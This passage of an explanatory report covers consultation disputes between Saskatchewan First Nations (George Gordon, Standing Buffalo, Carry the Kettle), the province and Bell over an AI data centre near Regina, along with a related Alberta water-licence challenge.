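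Some members of George Gordon oppose the project. Janna Pratt, a member who lives in Regina, told Raine that the First Nation had bought the land across the road to turn it into a reserve, and that the data centre would limit how people could use it. She wanted the land to be a hub where members could reconnect with their culture. Pratt expected the data centre to employ "one or two out of a nation of thousands". Her figure is a guess, but the number may well be small, since the site would have only 80 permanent jobs.

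Pratt also made the first request for a federal review, in May. In her *Formal Request for Designation*, she correctly wrote that the Crown couldn't delegate its duty to consult to Bell or George Gordon Developments. She also argued that the First Nation's Land Code, its own law on land use, required community meetings and a vote of members. This argument is weaker because a land code governs a First Nation's own reserve land, and Bell is building on neighbouring private land.

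Pratt would face another obstacle in court. Governments owe the duty to a First Nation as a group, and its chief and council normally represent it. An individual member usually needs the group's authority to bring a claim about its rights, and George Gordon's leaders support the data centre. This legal obstacle doesn't affect the merits of her objections about noise or land use.

The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada turned down her request because construction was too far along, without ruling on whether anyone had consulted George Gordon First Nation.

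### Standing Buffalo's request for documents

Standing Buffalo Dakota First Nation's legal position is different because it never signed Treaty 4. Its reserve is near Fort Qu'Appelle, northeast of Regina, and it had 1,346 members in 2024. On 15 July that year, the federal government apologised to Dakota and Lakota First Nations for its past treatment of them and recognised their Section 35 rights. Three days later, Standing Buffalo told companies in its *Official Notice to Industry on Duty to Consult* (2024) that its territory was unceded, meaning it had never given up the land, and that projects there needed its consent.

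The courts have not gone this far. The federal recognition strengthens Standing Buffalo's claim to be consulted but doesn't establish its title to the land around Regina. Without a court ruling or an agreement on title, the province probably has to consult Standing Buffalo about decisions that could harm its rights but doesn't need its consent.

In a letter dated 2 October, Chief Rodger Redman gave Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, 10 business days to respond. Hayter (2026), in *Sask. First Nation demands consultation on AI data centre near Regina*, reported that the letter covered groundwater monitoring, cooling, power generation, equipment disposal and the eventual restoration of the site. Redman told Hayter that he also worried about gas bills, because the project would use a third of the province's natural gas. He may have meant electricity, since the expansion could use about a third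 as much electricity as SaskPower sells in a year.

Redman also complained that governments were ignoring the effects of quadrupling the first phase. His complaint is stronger because the first phase had no environmental assessment, although he believed it had one.

Dan Rink of Bell AI Fabric replied on 16 October, within the deadline. *Bell Won't Share AI Data Centre Documents With Sask. First Nation* (Blake, 2026) reports that he provided public information on cooling, water, power, equipment recycling and the site's eventual closure, and offered to meet the chief and council. According to Bamhour, Bell also told the First Nation that the data centre would not draw water from the aquifer or discharge any into it, and that the company was monitoring neighbouring wells.

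Bell didn't share the documents themselves, which included its correspondence with regulators and technical documents on the cooling system, computing equipment and planned expansion. Rink described many of them as technical reports, commercial agreements and regulatory correspondence. He wrote that Bell doesn't release such documents "outside the regulatory processes they were prepared for" or outside the agreements that govern them.

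This is a good reason to withhold a lease or a power contract but a poor one to withhold a groundwater study, because the first phase had no environmental assessment in which Standing Buffalo could have seen such a study. Rink told Bamhour that being a good neighbour meant "answering questions openly". Bell did answer questions, but the First Nation's experts can't check the answers without the reports they are based on.

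Blake relied on CTV News, which belongs to Bell's parent company, for this account, but Bamhour's report for CKOM supports the main point.

Standing Buffalo then asked Bell to confirm by 5 p.m. on 16 November whether it would share the information and take part in the First Nation's own review. That review follows protocols that Standing Buffalo adopted in February 2025. Elders, the chief and council, and a technical committee assess each project, and the developer needs their explicit consent before proceeding.

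Bell may be reluctant to join a process that would let Standing Buffalo reject the data centre. In response to Bell's offer to meet, Standing Buffalo said it would treat any meeting only as information sharing, not as a sign of its consent or a replacement for consultation by the Crown. Both sides seem to have been protecting their legal positions, which makes an informal solution harder.

What happened after the deadline is unclear. As of early December, there were no readily available reports of a further reply from Bell, a meeting or an agreement to share the documents.

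### Carry the Kettle's call for a pause

Carry the Kettle First Nation's main reserve is about 90 kilometres east of the site. Cairns (2026) reported in *Two First Nations demand engagement on Bell AI Data Centre project* that the First Nation had posted its concerns about the data centre on Facebook on 5 October. It wanted governments and Bell to pause the project until there had been a proper environmental assessment and they had consulted and accommodated the First Nation under the treaty.

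Carry the Kettle First Nation said it had sent a registered letter to Premier Scott Moe and Bell on 13 May asking for more information, and had received no reply, according to paNOW's *Carry the Kettle First Nation call on provincial and federal governments* (2026). If so, the province's silence matters more legally than Bell's refusal to share its documents with Standing Buffalo, because the premier represents the Crown. Even the lightest duty to consult requires a government to share information and respond to concerns.

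Chief Cliff Thomson's main worry was water. He said that the reserve sits above an aquifer, that people in the area raise cattle and face drought, and that the First Nation didn't know where the data centre would get its water or what the effects would be.

paNOW's story added an estimate that a 1.2 GW data centre would use 2.1 billion to 18.9 billion gallons of water a year. That range fits evaporative cooling, which Bell doesn't plan to use. At 90 kilometres, the campus itself is unlikely to affect the reserve's water, but the expansion's power station could, depending on its location and cooling.

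Carry the Kettle also said that on 3 September, eleven days before Bell announced the expansion, the federal government exempted gas-fired power plants from impact assessment. If that is right, a federal review of Bell's power station is much less likely, although the minister might still be able to order one. The provincial assessment would then be the main chance for First Nations to see detailed studies before construction.

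### The province's position and the courts

The province does not appear to have said publicly whether it owes First Nations a duty to consult about the data centre. Its March announcement mentioned George Gordon First Nation in connection with contracts, jobs and surplus heat, but not consultation. The province may believe that a project on private farmland doesn't trigger the duty, or it may have consulted some First Nations privately, but neither explanation is easy to confirm.

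In 2010, the province adopted a consultation policy under which it didn't accept claims that Aboriginal title still exists in Saskatchewan. In July 2024, before Bell chose the site, Standing Buffalo gave the province notice of possible legal action over the duty to consult and asked it to change the policy to reflect the First Nation's title claim.

As of early December 2026, no First Nation appeared to have gone to court over Bell's data centre. Redman had said in October that Standing Buffalo was prepared to do so, and the First Nation had warned of "substantial and far-reaching legal proceedings" if Bell didn't reply. Bell replied but didn't provide the documents. A case about consultation would probably have to challenge a government decision, with Bell involved because it relies on that decision.

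A case in Alberta may give both sides some guidance. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation is challenging the water licence for Wonder Valley, the data centre that protesters discussed at the Edmonton rally. Fasken's *Dispute over AI data centre water rights continues* (2026) gives the licensed volume as 6 million cubic metres a year, so the 24 million reported from the rally may be an earlier or longer-term figure. Alberta's consultation office had decided that the reduced amount didn't trigger the duty to consult.

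Te Ao Māori News reported in *Canadian tribe claims victory in first battle* (2026) that a judge refused in August to let the company ODL join the case because its connection to the licence was too speculative. The court was due to hear the challenge in December. Its ruling won't bind Saskatchewan's courts, but it could show how judges treat a province that approves water for a data centre without consulting the First Nation downstream.
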